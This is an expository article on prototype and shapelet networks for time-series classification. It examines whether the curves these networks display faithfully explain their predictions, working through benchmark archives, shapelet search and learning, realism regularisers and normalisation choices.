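# Prototype and shapelet networks for time-series classification

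## What a prototype of a time series claims to show

A time-series classifier is a program that labels a recording of measurements over time, such as an electrocardiogram or the motion of a smartwatch. Some classifiers explain the label visually by showing a curve, called a prototype or shapelet, beside the recording and shading the stretch of the recording that matched it. *ProtoTSNet* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025), a paper on one such network, gives the intended reading as "this subsequence from the input instance resembles that prototypical part from the training set". This kind of explanation is appealing because a cardiologist can compare two curves but can't readily interpret a table of network weights. However, a convincing picture is not enough to establish that the curve is the pattern that produced the label.

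### The terms, on one heartbeat recording

*The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) includes a small set of heart recordings called AtrialFibrillation. Each is a five-second electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity) from a patient with an irregular heart rhythm. It contains two signals, each measured 128 times a second, which gives 640 measurements per signal.

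Those measurements, in time order, are a *time series*. Each of the two signals is a *channel*. A series is univariate if it has one channel and multivariate if it has several. The recording is a matrix $X \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times T}$, with $d = 2$ channels and $T = 640$ time steps. A *segment*, which many papers call a "subsequence", is any run of consecutive steps. For example, steps 200 to 299 are a segment that covers about 0.8 seconds, or roughly one beat.

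*Classification* means giving each recording one label from a fixed list. Here the label depends on whether the irregular rhythm went on for at least an hour after the recording (class n), stopped by itself a minute or more after it (class s), or stopped within a second of its end (class t). A classifier is a function from such matrices to $\{1, \dots, C\}$, with $C = 3$, and training fits it to labelled recordings. Its *accuracy* is the share of new recordings that it labels correctly.

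To measure how closely one beat resembles another, a program needs a *distance*, a number that is small for a close match. Euclidean distance compares the values at each position $t$ in two segments $a$ and $b$, and is calculated as $\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - b_t)^2}$. A beat that is taller than another of the same shape, or slightly later, ends up far from it. Many methods therefore rescale each segment first (z-normalisation) or use a distance that tolerates stretching in time (dynamic time warping, DTW).

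A *shapelet* is a short curve whose distance to the best-matching segment of a series helps to predict the class. If recordings of class t tend to contain a certain kind of beat and other recordings do not, a curve of that beat makes a good shapelet. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which is to search the training data for informative segments, turn each series into a list of its distances from them, and give that list to an ordinary classifier.

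Neural networks usually compare vectors computed from the series rather than its raw values. An *encoder*, the first part of the network, turns the series into one vector or a sequence of vectors, which lie in the *latent space*. In a convolutional encoder, each vector in the sequence depends on a limited window of the input, called its receptive field. An *autoencoder* adds a decoder, which turns a latent vector back into a curve, and training pushes that curve towards the original input.

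A *prototype* is a point in input space or latent space that the model compares with an input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built an influential version for images in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Their network encodes the input, computes the squared distance from the encoding to each prototype, and scores each class by a weighted sum of those distances, with learned weights. A decoder converts each prototype into an image. They note that the word "prototype" has several meanings. This is also true in work on time series, where some papers use it for a whole recording and others for a segment. Małkus and colleagues use it for a segment that spans all channels, a *prototypical part*, which their network compares with stretches of the encoded series.

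### Explanations built in and explanations computed afterwards

Class activation mapping is a common way to explain an ordinary network already trained on the heart recordings. It colours each of the 640 steps by how much that step contributed to a class's score. Surveys such as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) call this *post hoc* (after the fact) and contrast it with *ante hoc* methods, in which the model's structure supplies the explanation. Prototype networks are mostly ante hoc.

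Rudin (2018) makes the case for preferring built-in explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main point is that a second model, fitted to explain a first, can match its predictions while relying on different features. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which the program never used. She also objects that heat maps show which part of an image matters to a network but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially alike.

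A prototype network largely avoids the first problem. The distance to the prototype enters the class score directly, which is why Li and colleagues call their explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes". The claim is fair for the distances, which are measured in latent space. But the reader sees a curve, which a decoder drew or someone copied from a training recording, and a shaded stretch of the input, whose edges the designer of the display had to choose. The architecture guarantees that the network made a comparison, but not that the drawing shows it accurately.

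### The two archives

Most of the experimental results use datasets from two public collections. Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside, released the first in 2002 with 16 datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes how this collection grew to 85 datasets in 2015 and 128 in 2018, all univariate. Each dataset has a fixed division into training and test data, so that research groups can check each other's results exactly. Each also comes with the error rate of a simple method that gives each test series the label of its nearest training series.

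Some of these "time series" are not measured over time. Several datasets contain outlines of leaves or fish traced from photographs. In the Strawberry dataset, the horizontal axis is the wavelength of light, and each position corresponds to the same wavelength in every sample. Some datasets in the collection are also very small, such as Beef, which has 30 training examples for five classes.

The second collection, the UEA archive from the University of East Anglia, is the multivariate counterpart of the first. Bagnall and colleagues assembled 30 datasets with 2 to 1,345 channels, 8 to 17,984 time steps and 2 to 39 classes. Published averages over the 30 datasets include AtrialFibrillation, one of the smallest. It has 15 training and 15 test recordings, so a single test recording changes the accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. The averages also include SelfRegulationSCP2, although Bagnall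 and colleagues write that it is unclear whether its signals contain any information about the label.

In March 2026, Middlehurst and colleagues expanded the UEA archive from 30 problems to 133 and renamed it Multiverse. They also observe that many earlier studies tested on a narrow or hand-picked subset of the original 30, which makes their averages hard to compare.

### Four conditions

Suppose a display shows a shaded beat in a patient's ECG next to a prototype of class A. The reader takes this to mean that the input belongs to class A because the beat looks like the prototype. The display shows the pattern the model relied on only if four conditions hold, and each can fail even when the other three hold.

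1. The curve shown is what the model compares with. This fails if the model measures distance to a learned vector and the screen shows the nearest real heartbeat instead, complete with a small notch that the vector does not encode.
2. The match score depends only on the highlighted segment. In a network with a wide receptive field, a change to the beat *before* the shaded one can alter the score while the shaded beat stays exactly as it was.
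3. What the model scores as similar looks similar to a reader. An encoder may send a tall narrow spike and a low broad hump to almost the same vector, and the hump then counts as an excellent match for the spike.
4. The decision depends on that match. If the final layer gives this prototype a weight near zero, the beat may fit the curve perfectly and the label will still come from somewhere else.

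The third condition is at least easy to check by eye for photographs, since anyone can say whether two birds look alike. Rojat and colleagues point out that people have no such instinct for signals drawn as curves, and they expect judgements by eye to be less useful for time series than for images or text. Cardiologists can judge curves better than most people, but only for ECGs.

Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee that a prototype isolates the pattern. Małkus and colleagues tested their network on artificial series of 100 steps in which only the first 40 carried information about the class. The network's accuracy on this test was 100%, but one of its four prototypes, each 20 steps long, included a substantial stretch of the uninformative part. They explain that a partial overlap with the informative part is enough to produce a strong match, so nothing in training forced the prototype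 to line up with it. A reader who took the entire prototype for the pattern would have been partly wrong.

### Why high accuracy does not establish any of them

The conditions concern how the model reached a label and how someone drew the result, so accuracy, which only counts correct labels, does not test them. This is almost a matter of logic for the first and third conditions, because replacing every curve on the screen with a random one would change no predictions. For the second, high accuracy can even be a bad sign, because an encoder that takes in the whole recording has more information than one restricted to a single beat.

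A model can classify well without meeting the fourth condition if the label can come from a match other than the strongest one. On Libras, a dataset of hand movements from Brazilian sign language with 15 classes, Małkus and colleagues counted how often the prototype with the strongest match belonged to the true class. The median over the classes was 90%, but the figure for one class was 8%, so showing the best match for that class would nearly always have meant showing a curve from the wrong class. Overall accuracy in that configuration was 85.6%. Because the classes are of equal size, misclassifying every example of this one would lower overall accuracy by fewer than 7 points, so the overall figure cannot show how well the model classified it.

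On many benchmark datasets, a classifier can do well without using any temporal pattern. Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023), in *Never a Dull Moment*, reduced every series in the UCR archive to its mean and standard deviation and trained a linear classifier on those two numbers. Neither number depends on the order of the values, so the classifier had no information about shape. It beat chance on 69 of the 128 problems and reached 100% on two. One of these, GunPointOldVersusYoung, records the horizontal position of an actor's hand during a pointing gesture, and the task is to tell a younger actor from an older one. The younger actor's hand position has a lower mean and varies less, which is consistent with a shorter body and arm. A prototype network that scored 100% on this dataset might be separating the actors by arm length, even though the prototypes it displayed would look like gestures.

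Henderson and colleagues do not claim that order is irrelevant in general. When they added 22 features, most of them sensitive to order, accuracy rose by 33.7 percentage points on average over the 124 problems where they could compute them. But on 45 of those problems, they found no statistically significant difference.

Rescaling each series to mean zero and standard deviation one removes this shortcut. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) rescales the series in every problem this way but includes a baseline built from quantiles, because the distribution of the rescaled values can still carry information about the class, regardless of their order. Dau and colleagues supply the older UCR datasets already rescaled but kept raw values where they could for the 2018 additions, so a result on "the UCR archive" may mix rescaled and raw data.

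Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, tested whether classifiers depend on the order of the time steps. They applied one random reordering to every series in a dataset, training and test alike. Each position still corresponds to the same original time step in every series, but shapes such as a heartbeat or a gesture are destroyed. They then trained two standard time-series classifiers, MiniRocket and Catch22, five times each on the original and the scrambled data. Accuracy on the scrambled version was at least as high, or fell by no more than the combined spread of the runs, on 38 of 112 datasets for MiniRocket and 36 for Catch22. They attribute this mainly to alignment. When the informative feature is always at the same position, a classifier can treat that position like a column in a table. *Back to Basics* (2023) similarly reports that methods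 designed for ordinary tables came within 10 percentage points of time-series methods on about half of the datasets in each archive.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the classifier had not relied on temporal information on such datasets. Their test does not establish this, because they trained afresh on the scrambled data. It shows that a classifier *can* manage without shape, but the one trained on intact recordings may well have used it. Even the weaker conclusion is damaging enough for judging an explanation, since on about a third of the archive one would expect a high score whether or not the classifier uses shape.

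Higher accuracy than other methods does not show that a network's prototypes are responsible for the improvement. Dau and colleagues discuss several papers that used wavelets, which describe a signal at several levels of detail at once, and credited their better results to those several levels. On the CBF dataset, wavelets do cut the error of the nearest-neighbour method from 0.148 to 0.05. But averaging the series over short blocks, which involves only one level of detail, gives the same 0.05, and plain smoothing gives 0.055. The gain was real, but the explanation for it was probably wrong. Dau and colleagues advise anyone who credits an improvement to some property of a method to remove that property and see whether the results get worse. A prototype network that outperforms other methods needs the same test before anyone credits the improvement to the prototypes it displays.

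## Shapelets: from searched segments to learned curves

A shapelet classifier is the simplest case for the four conditions because it has no encoder and compares a short curve directly with the measurements. In the first versions, that curve was a segment copied from a training series. Later versions fit its values by gradient descent, which avoids a slow search but can produce a curve that no recording contains.

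### Searching for the best segment

Ye and Keogh (2009), in *Time Series Shapelets*, introduced the idea with two plants that people often confuse, the stinging nettle and a verbena nicknamed "false nettle". They converted the outline of each leaf into a series. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare whole outlines, did not do significantly better than guessing, apparently because insect bites and variation in stem length obscured the subtle differences in shape. But the short segment where the stem meets the leaf did separate the species, because the angle there is almost a right angle in the nettle and much shallower in the verbena.

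Their method finds such segments by exhaustive search. Every segment of every training series, at every permitted length, is a candidate. For each candidate, the method computes the Euclidean distance to the best-matching segment in each training series.

To score a candidate, Ye and Keogh look for the threshold that best divides these numbers. They measure the division by *information gain*, which is the drop in entropy. If a proportion $p$ of a set belongs to class A and the rest to class B, the entropy of the set is

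$$I = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is zero when all members have the same class. If a threshold divides the dataset $D$ into $D_1$ and $D_2$, which contain fractions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the series, the gain is

$$I(D)-\big[f_1 I(D_1)+f_2 I(D_2)\big].$$

Their worked example has six series of class A and four of class B, so the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.673. The threshold puts five As on the near side, which has entropy zero, and the sixth A on the far side with the four Bs, which has entropy 0.500. Each side holds half the series, so the average entropy after the split is 0.250 and the gain is 0.673 − 0.250 = 0.423. The shapelet is the candidate whose best threshold gives the largest gain.

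The Trace dataset, with 200 series of 275 steps, yields 7,480,200 candidate shapelets of three steps or more, and Ye and Keogh estimate that a brute-force search would take about three days. They save time by abandoning a distance calculation once the partial sum exceeds the smallest distance so far. They also drop a candidate when even the most favourable outcome for the remaining series could not beat the best gain so far. Neither shortcut changes the result, and together they made the search about a thousand times faster on a synthetic dataset of lightning signals.

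Ye and Keogh note that several candidate shapelets frequently tie for the highest information gain, especially in small datasets. They suggest choosing the longest, the shortest or the one with the widest margin between the classes. The shapelet shown to a reader may therefore be one of several that separate the training data equally well, and a different tie-breaking rule could select another.

One shapelet and its threshold give a yes-or-no answer. For harder problems, Ye and Keogh build a decision tree with a shapelet at every branching point. For the GunPoint dataset, in which an actor either draws a gun or mimes the same movement with an empty hand, one shapelet is enough. It comes from the empty-handed class and shows a dip, where the hand drops slightly past its resting position and comes back. An actor with a gun returns the hand to the holster more carefully, and the dip is missing.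 The tree labelled 93.3% of the test series correctly, compared with 91.3% for the nearest-neighbour method with Euclidean distance.

This is about as good as an explanation by curve gets, since anyone can check it against the video. But half of the explanation depends on an absence, because a recording is labelled "gun" when none of its segments comes close enough to the dip. The usual display, which puts the recording's closest segment beside the shapelet, would wrongly suggest that the recording got this label because the two match.

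### From one question to a list of distances

Lines, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *A Shapelet Transform for Time Series Classification*, separated the shapelet search from the decision tree. Their program scans the training data once, z-normalising every segment before comparing it, and ranks the candidates from each series. Where two candidates from the same series overlap, it discards the worse one, then keeps the best $k$ overall. An ordinary classifier takes each series' distances to these $k$ shapelets as input. Hills and colleagues published the journal version in 2014.

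Separating the shapelet search from the classifier made no significant difference by itself. On 26 datasets, an ordinary decision tree trained on the distances did about as well as a tree with the search built in. The improvement came from classifiers that combine many distances. Among eight classifiers, a linear support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum of the distances, had an average rank of 2.86, compared with 6.27 for the original shapelet tree. The approach still did badly on some datasets. On Adiac, the linear classifier reached 23.8% accuracy, while whole-series matching with dynamic time warping reached 61.1%.

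Lines and colleagues used half as many shapelets as there are time steps in a series, or 75 for GunPoint. Accuracy on GunPoint rose from 89.3% with their version of the shapelet tree to 100% with the linear classifier, but the explanation grew from a single question about a dip to a weighted sum of 75 distances.

### Learning the curve by gradient descent

Ye and Keogh acknowledged that a shapelet could in principle take infinitely many shapes, but for simplicity they searched only segments of the training series. In *Learning time-series shapelets* (2014), Grabocka, Schilling and colleagues dropped this restriction and optimised the shapelet's values instead. The full derivation is in two sets of lecture notes, Grabocka's *Time-series Classification* and Lipiński's *Time Series Classification with Shapelets*.

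Take two classes, with labels $y_i \in \{0,1\}$. Series $i$ has values $x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,T}$, and shapelet $k$ has values $s_{k,1},\dots,s_{k,L}$. The shapelet fits at $J = T-L+1$ positions along the series. At position $j$, the mean squared distance is

$$D_{i,k,j}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(x_{i,j+l-1}-s_{k,l}\right)^2,$$

and the distance from the series to the shapelet is the smallest of these, $M_{i,k}=\min_j D_{i,k,j}$.

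The minimum is awkward for gradient descent because it has no derivative where two windows tie. Grabocka and colleagues replace it with a *soft minimum*, a weighted average in which closer windows count for more:

$$\hat M_{i,k}=\frac{\sum_{j} D_{i,k,j}\,e^{\alpha D_{i,k,j}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha D_{i,k,j}}},\qquad \alpha\le 0.$$

Suppose a series has only two windows, at distances 1 and 4 from the shapelet, and $\alpha=-1$. The weights are $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$ and $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$, so the soft minimum is $(0.368\times 1+0.018\times 4)/(0.368+0.018)\approx 1.14$, slightly above the true minimum of 1. With $\alpha=0$ it would be the plain average, 2.5, and it approaches 1 as $\alpha$ becomes more negative.

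The error of 0.14 grows with the number of windows. If one window is at distance 1 and a thousand are at distance 4, the soft minimum at $\alpha=-1$ is 3.94. The score then mostly reflects the windows that do not match, so a display that highlighted only the best one would break condition 2. At $\alpha=-10$ the problem practically disappears.

Kidger, Morrill and Lyons (2020), in *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series*, consider the soft minimum unnecessary because the ordinary minimum is already differentiable almost everywhere. Standard software sends the gradient through the closest window, and exact ties are rare with real-valued measurements. Their objection is about convenience in training, but an exact minimum also makes the score easier to explain, because the score depends on the values in only one window.

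The classifier is a weighted sum of the distances,

$$\hat y_i=w_0+\sum_{k}w_k\hat M_{i,k},$$

and the logistic function $\sigma(\hat y)=1/(1+e^{-\hat y})$ turns it into a probability of class 1. Training minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty on large weights:

$$F=\sum_i\Big[-y_i\log\sigma(\hat y_i)-(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat y_i)\big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_k w_k^2 .$$

What remains is to find how the loss changes when one value of one shapelet changes. By the chain rule, series $i$ contributes

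$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial s_{k,l}}=\big(\sigma(\hat y_i)-y_i\big)\,w_k\sum_{j}\frac{e^{\alpha D_{i,k,j}}\big(1+\alpha(D_{i,k,j}-\hat M_{i,k})\big)}{\sum_{j'}e^{\alpha D_{i,k,j'}}}\cdot\frac{2}{L}\big(s_{k,l}-x_{i,j+l-1}\big).$$

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the classifier's weight for the shapelet. The fraction is the derivative of the soft minimum with respect to one window's distance, by the quotient rule, and the last term is the derivative of the squared difference. The gradient for $w_k$ is the prediction error times $\hat M_{i,k}$, plus a term from the penalty. The algorithm goes through the training series one at a time, takes a small step against each gradient, and repeats this for a fixed number of passes.

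With an exact minimum, only the best window contributes to the sum. Suppose $w_k$ is negative, so that a small distance counts towards class 1. The step then moves the shapelet towards the best window of a class 1 series, where the prediction error is negative, and away from the best window of a class 0 series, where the error is positive. The weight penalty does not involve the shapelet's values, so nothing in $F$ keeps the shapelet near the data.

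Grabocka and colleagues tested the method on 28 datasets against 13 others and reported a statistically significant improvement in wins and ranks. These measures show how often a method comes first and where it places on average, but not the size of its lead. One reason to expect an improvement is that the search scores each segment alone, whereas gradient descent fits all the shapelets together and can find ones that work well in combination even if each would be weak alone. Learning also scales better. According to Kidger and colleagues, the computation grows as $N^2T^4$ for searching and $NT^2$ for learning, where $N$ is the number of series and $T$ is their length, so doubling the length multiplies the first by 16 and the second by 4.

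Suehiro, Kuwahara and colleagues (2016) point out in *Time Series Classification Based on Random Shapelets* that the learned shapelets depend heavily on their starting values because the loss has many local minima. Two training runs on the same data may therefore produce different curves.

### Shapelets as convolution filters

Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization*, describe a learned-shapelet model as very similar to a neural network with one convolutional layer. Expanding the squared distance between a window $x$ and a shapelet $s$ makes the connection exact:

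$$\sum_l (x_l-s_l)^2=\sum_l x_l^2-2\sum_l x_l s_l+\sum_l s_l^2 .$$

A convolution filter slides along the series and computes $\sum_l x_l s_l$ at each position, which is the middle term without its factor of −2. The last term is the same for every window, so the classifier's constant $w_0$ can absorb it. The two methods therefore differ only in the first term, the window's sum of squares.

If every window has mean zero and standard deviation one, that first term always equals $L$, and

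$$M=1+\frac{1}{L}\sum_l s_l^2-\frac{2}{L}\max_j\sum_l x_{j+l-1}\,s_l .$$

The closest window is then the one with the largest filter response. A minimum over distances followed by a linear classifier computes the same function as a convolution followed by a maximum over time and a linear classifier, apart from a constant and the sign of the weights.

Without normalisation, shapelet distance and filter response can rank matches differently. Take the shapelet (1, 2, 1). An exact copy has squared distance 0 and filter response 6. A bump three times as tall, (3, 6, 3), has squared distance 24 and filter response 18, so it is a worse match by distance but a better one by filter response. A reader who saw the filter drawn as a curve would probably expect the exact copy to match best.

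### Presence, absence and the sign of a weight

In the linear classifier, $w_k$ multiplies a distance, which is small when the pattern is present. The pattern's presence therefore raises the score for class 1 if $w_k$ is negative, and its absence raises the score if $w_k$ is positive. For example, if $w_k=+2$ and the distance to the closest window grows from 0.5 to 3, the score for class 1 rises by 5 because the series no longer contains anything like the curve.

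"This recording belongs to class 1 because it resembles this curve" is a correct explanation only when the weight on the distance is negative. For a positive weight, an accurate display would show that the recording lacks the pattern, with no matching segment to shade. Kidger and colleagues apply the linear classifier to the logarithms of the distances, and likewise read a very negative coefficient as a sign that similarity to the shapelet matters. The convolutional network of Wang and colleagues uses the opposite sign convention, because a larger response means a better match.

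With more than two classes, each shapelet has one weight per class, and the signs are harder to interpret. The usual softmax function turns the class scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to all of a shapelet's weights leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between the weights matter. A shapelet can have a negative weight for class A and still be evidence against A, if its weight for class B is more negative.

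### A curve that resembles nothing

A learned shapelet can separate the classes perfectly without resembling either of them. In a minimal example, each series is a single number, with one class at 0 and the other at 1, and the shapelet is at 3. The squared distances are 9 and 4, so a threshold of 6.5 classifies every series correctly. But the shapelet is further from both classes than they are from each other, and it "matches" the class at 1 only because the class at 0 is even further away.

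Training does not correct this, and in this example makes it worse. Let class 1 be the series at 1, and set $w_1=-1$ and $w_0=6.5$. The scores are −2.5 and 2.5, so each predicted probability is off by 0.076. The series at 0 contributes −0.455 to the gradient and the series at 1 contributes +0.303, for a total of −0.152. The next step therefore moves the shapelet above 3, away from all the data.

The gap between the two squared distances, $s^2-(s-1)^2=2s-1$, grows as the shapelet $s$ moves away. A larger gap gives the same separation with a smaller weight, so the penalty on weights also favours distant shapelets. In this case the objective has no minimum, because moving $s$ further out and shrinking $w_1$ can always lower it.

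Something similar can happen with longer series. When a shapelet's values are very large, the term $\sum_l x_l^2$ in the expansion above becomes negligible next to $2\sum_l x_l s_l$, and the shapelet works as a convolution filter. It then measures how far each window extends in the shapelet's direction, not how closely the window resembles the shapelet's curve. This can be an excellent feature for classification, but it makes little sense to plot the shapelet next to the recording for visual comparison.

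The experiments of Suehiro and colleagues show how little resemblance classification needs. They built three equally large collections of candidate curves for each of 11 UCR datasets: all training segments within a range of lengths, random walks with steps of realistic size, and sequences of independent random values. A linear classifier that gives most candidates a weight of zero then selected from each collection. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy was 93.2% with real segments, 93.2% with random walks and 91.0% with independent random values. (For datasets with several classes, these figures average the accuracy of separating each class from the rest, which is an easier task than naming the class.)

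Suehiro and colleagues report that the top-weighted random walks on GunPoint looked roughly like the top-weighted real segments, so selecting from a large enough random collection may sometimes recover a realistic shape. However, sequences of independent random values, which are far too jagged to look like the movement of a hand, still reached 97.6% on the same dataset, against 98.0% for real segments.

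Learned shapelets have the same problem in practice. For each of nine datasets, Wang and colleagues plotted the three most influential shapelets over the training series that matched them best, and many followed the series poorly. Kidger and colleagues found a clearer failure on PenDigits, which records the pen's position at eight points while someone writes a digit. The most important shapelet for the digit 0 was also the most important for 1. For five of the ten digits, the training example closest to the digit's most important shapelet showed a different digit. Kidger and colleagues describe most of the shapelets as little more than random noise, although the model was 97.5% accurate.

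### Two ways to keep the curve realistic

Wang and colleagues add a second network, a *discriminator*, that learns to distinguish shapelets from real segments. The method adapts generative adversarial networks, in which one network, the generator, produces artificial data and another is trained to detect it. The discriminator here receives the classifier's convolution filters instead of a generator's output. Training changes the filters until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them from real segments.

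Each round of training has three steps. The classifier first trains as usual, to reduce its classification loss. Then the discriminator $G$, which assigns a number to any short curve, trains to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[G(\tilde s)]-\mathbb{E}[G(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla G(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2\big],$$

where $\tilde s$ is a shapelet, $x$ is a segment from the training data and $\hat x$ is a random blend of the two. The first two terms push $G$ to give real segments higher numbers than shapelets. The third keeps its slope close to one, so that its output changes gradually as a shapelet becomes more realistic. In the last step, the shapelets themselves change so as to reduce $-\mathbb{E}[G(\tilde s)]$, which means raising their own numbers. The classification loss and the realism loss thus take turns changing the same filters.

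For each dataset, the network has 20 filters per class at each of three lengths: 20%, 40% and 60% of the series. On 85 UCR datasets, its mean accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.77 for the method of Grabocka and colleagues, a small but statistically significant difference. Wang and colleagues call this a satisfactory trade-off. The more relevant comparison is with their own network without the discriminator, which reached 0.80. Using the discriminator to make the shapelets realistic therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points on average. The drop was much larger on some datasets, such as Adiac, which has 37 classes and where accuracy fell from 0.767 to 0.399.

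They also suggest that the discriminator improved generalisation on a few datasets, such as HandOutlines, where their model scored 0.897, compared with 0.481 for the method of Grabocka and colleagues. But the same network scored 0.900 without the discriminator, so the improvement comes from the network, not the more realistic shapelets.

The evidence for realism consists of plots in which the regularised filters follow the training series much more closely than the unregularised ones do. Wang and colleagues do not report the filters' distance to the nearest real segment. Even a perfectly realistic filter would only partly satisfy condition 3, because the network still scores a window by its filter response, and the window with the strongest response need not be the one that looks most similar, as in the tall bump example.

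Kidger and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. They add a penalty equal to the distance from each shapelet to the closest training series,

$$\gamma\sum_k\min_i d(x_i,s_k),$$

where $d$ is already a minimum over positions. Each shapelet therefore has to lie near at least one real segment. In the one-point example, the penalty is 2 when the shapelet is at 3 (their $d$ is the distance itself, not its square), and falls to zero when the shapelet reaches 1.

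Their use of logarithms also favours shapelets close to the data. With plain squared distances, the gap between the two classes widens as the shapelet moves away from the data. With logarithms, the gap is $\ln 9-\ln 4=0.81$ for a shapelet at 3, but about 4.8 for one at 1.1. This cannot be enough in general, because they appear to have used the same kind of classifier for the unregularised shapelets that looked like noise on PenDigits.

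With the penalty, the PenDigits shapelets became recognisable. Each digit had a different most important shapelet, which lay close to an example of that digit. The shapelets for 5 and 6 look alike on the page but differ in direction, because people tend to draw the lower loops of the two digits in opposite directions. In a test on spoken words, Kidger and colleagues converted the shapelets back to sound, and report that the one most strongly associated with "left" captured the "eft". This is a useful check because most people can judge a spoken word much better by listening to it than by looking at its curve.

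The realistic shapelets did not appear to reduce accuracy. On PenDigits, accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 97.5% for the noisy shapelets. Over nine UEA datasets, the new method came within one standard deviation of the best result on seven, and the old one on three, with three training runs for each. The new method scored 88.4% on Epilepsy and the old one 72.9%, but on BasicMotions the old one was ahead, by 96.7% to 90.8%.

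It is harder to tell how much of the realism comes from the penalty, because Kidger and colleagues introduced it at the same time as learned shapelet lengths and a learned weight for each channel. They set $\gamma$ to 0.0001 by lowering it from 0.001 until test accuracy stopped improving. This protects accuracy but doesn't ensure that the penalty is strong enough to keep shapelets near the data in another dataset.

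The channel weights make a learned shapelet harder to interpret. The penalty uses the same weighted distance as the classifier, so a channel with a weight near zero barely affects either. In the speech data, which has 40 channels, the weights for the last 25 were much smaller than for the first 15. The shapelet's values in those 25 channels could therefore drift far from real speech with little increase in the penalty, and a plot that gave all 40 channels equal space would mostly show curves that hardly affect the classification.

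### What holds by construction

For a shapelet in input space, with an exact minimum and a linear classifier, the first two conditions hold by construction. The numbers on the screen are the same ones that the program subtracts from the series, and the match score depends only on the $L$ values in the highlighted window. The rest of the series matters only because it contains no closer window. (Rescaling the whole series beforehand weakens this slightly, since every value then depends on the overall mean and spread.)

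The fourth condition is at least easy to check, because each shapelet contributes $w_kM_k$ to the score. For a two-class problem, the network of Wang and colleagues has 120 filters, and their displays show two or three. Adding up the contributions would show how much of the score those two or three account for.

The third condition has no such guarantee. Nothing in gradient descent makes the learned curve look like the data, and both remedies only encourage a resemblance. Displaying the nearest real segment in place of the learned curve would meet the third condition but break the first. Replacing the shapelet inside the model as well restores the first condition, but it changes the classifier. In the one-point example, moving the shapelet from 3 to the nearest series, at 1, changes the squared distances from 9 and 4 to 1 and 0. Both are now below the old threshold of 6.5, so the model gives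 every series the same label until someone refits the threshold.

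## When two segments count as the same shape: offset, scale and warping

Condition 3 requires that segments the model scores as similar also look similar to a reader. Even a perfectly realistic shapelet fails this condition if the differences that affect the distance are not the ones that matter to the reader. A cardiologist comparing two beats will probably disregard a drifting baseline, and may or may not disregard a difference in height. The choice of distance determines in advance whether such differences count. A distance is *invariant* to a change, such as doubling the height of a peak, if the change does not affect its value.

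### Offset and scale

The shapelet (0, 2, 0) is a single peak. Its summed squared distance to the same peak at twice the height, (0, 4, 0), is 4, and so is its distance to the flat line (0, 0, 0). A classifier that uses this distance therefore gives both segments the same score, although most people would say that only the taller peak has the shapelet's shape.

Z-normalisation is the usual remedy. For a segment with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it replaces each value $a_t$ by

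$$\frac{a_t-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Both peaks become (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71), so the distance between them is zero. A raised peak such as (5, 7, 5) also becomes this curve, because subtracting the mean removes the offset. For the flat line, $\sigma$ is zero and the formula is undefined, so a program needs a separate rule. Nearly flat segments cause more trouble in practice. The segment (0, 0.01, 0) might be only sensor noise, yet after normalisation it matches the shapelet exactly.

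A milder option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls the result the zero-mean Euclidean distance, and recommends it where amplitude carries meaning. It doesn't help in the example, where the tall peak and the flat line are still tied, now at 8/3 each. But z-normalising would be worse when height distinguishes the classes. Doctors, for example, use the height of certain ECG waves as evidence of a thickened heart muscle, and a z-normalised shapelet can't represent that height.

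Many programs apply the same formula once to the whole series instead of to each segment. This removes the recording's overall offset and gain, which may depend on how well an electrode was attached, and keeps the height of one peak relative to another. The drawback is that a segment's normalised values can depend heavily on the rest of the recording. In the series (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), the peak stands 2.7 standard deviations above the baseline. If an artefact changes the fifth value to 10, the same peak stands only 0.55 above it. A shapelet that matched the peak before may no longer match it, although the original values in the highlighted segment are the same.

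Papers on shapelets differ in whether they rescale each segment before comparing it. Lines and colleagues rescale every segment, and *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison of classifiers, gives this as the standard shapelet distance. *Ensembles of Randomized Time Series Shapelets Provide Improved Accuracy* (2017) reports that this rescaling improves overall accuracy. By contrast, the learned-shapelet distance in Grabocka's lecture notes subtracts the values without rescaling the segments. The older UCR datasets come with each series already rescaled as a whole, so on them a learned shapelet of this kind compares heights relative to the spread of each recording.

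In *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform*, Guillaume, Vrain and Elloumi (2021) observe that whether scale matters depends heavily on the application, and that without prior knowledge there is no way to tell which distance to use. Their method copies 10,000 shapelets from random places in the training data and gives each one a fixed probability of using the z-normalised distance. When they varied this probability on 40 datasets, the accuracy ranks changed only slightly, and they settled on 0.8. With no normalised shapelets, the method did no better than an older shapelet classifier that it otherwise outperformed.

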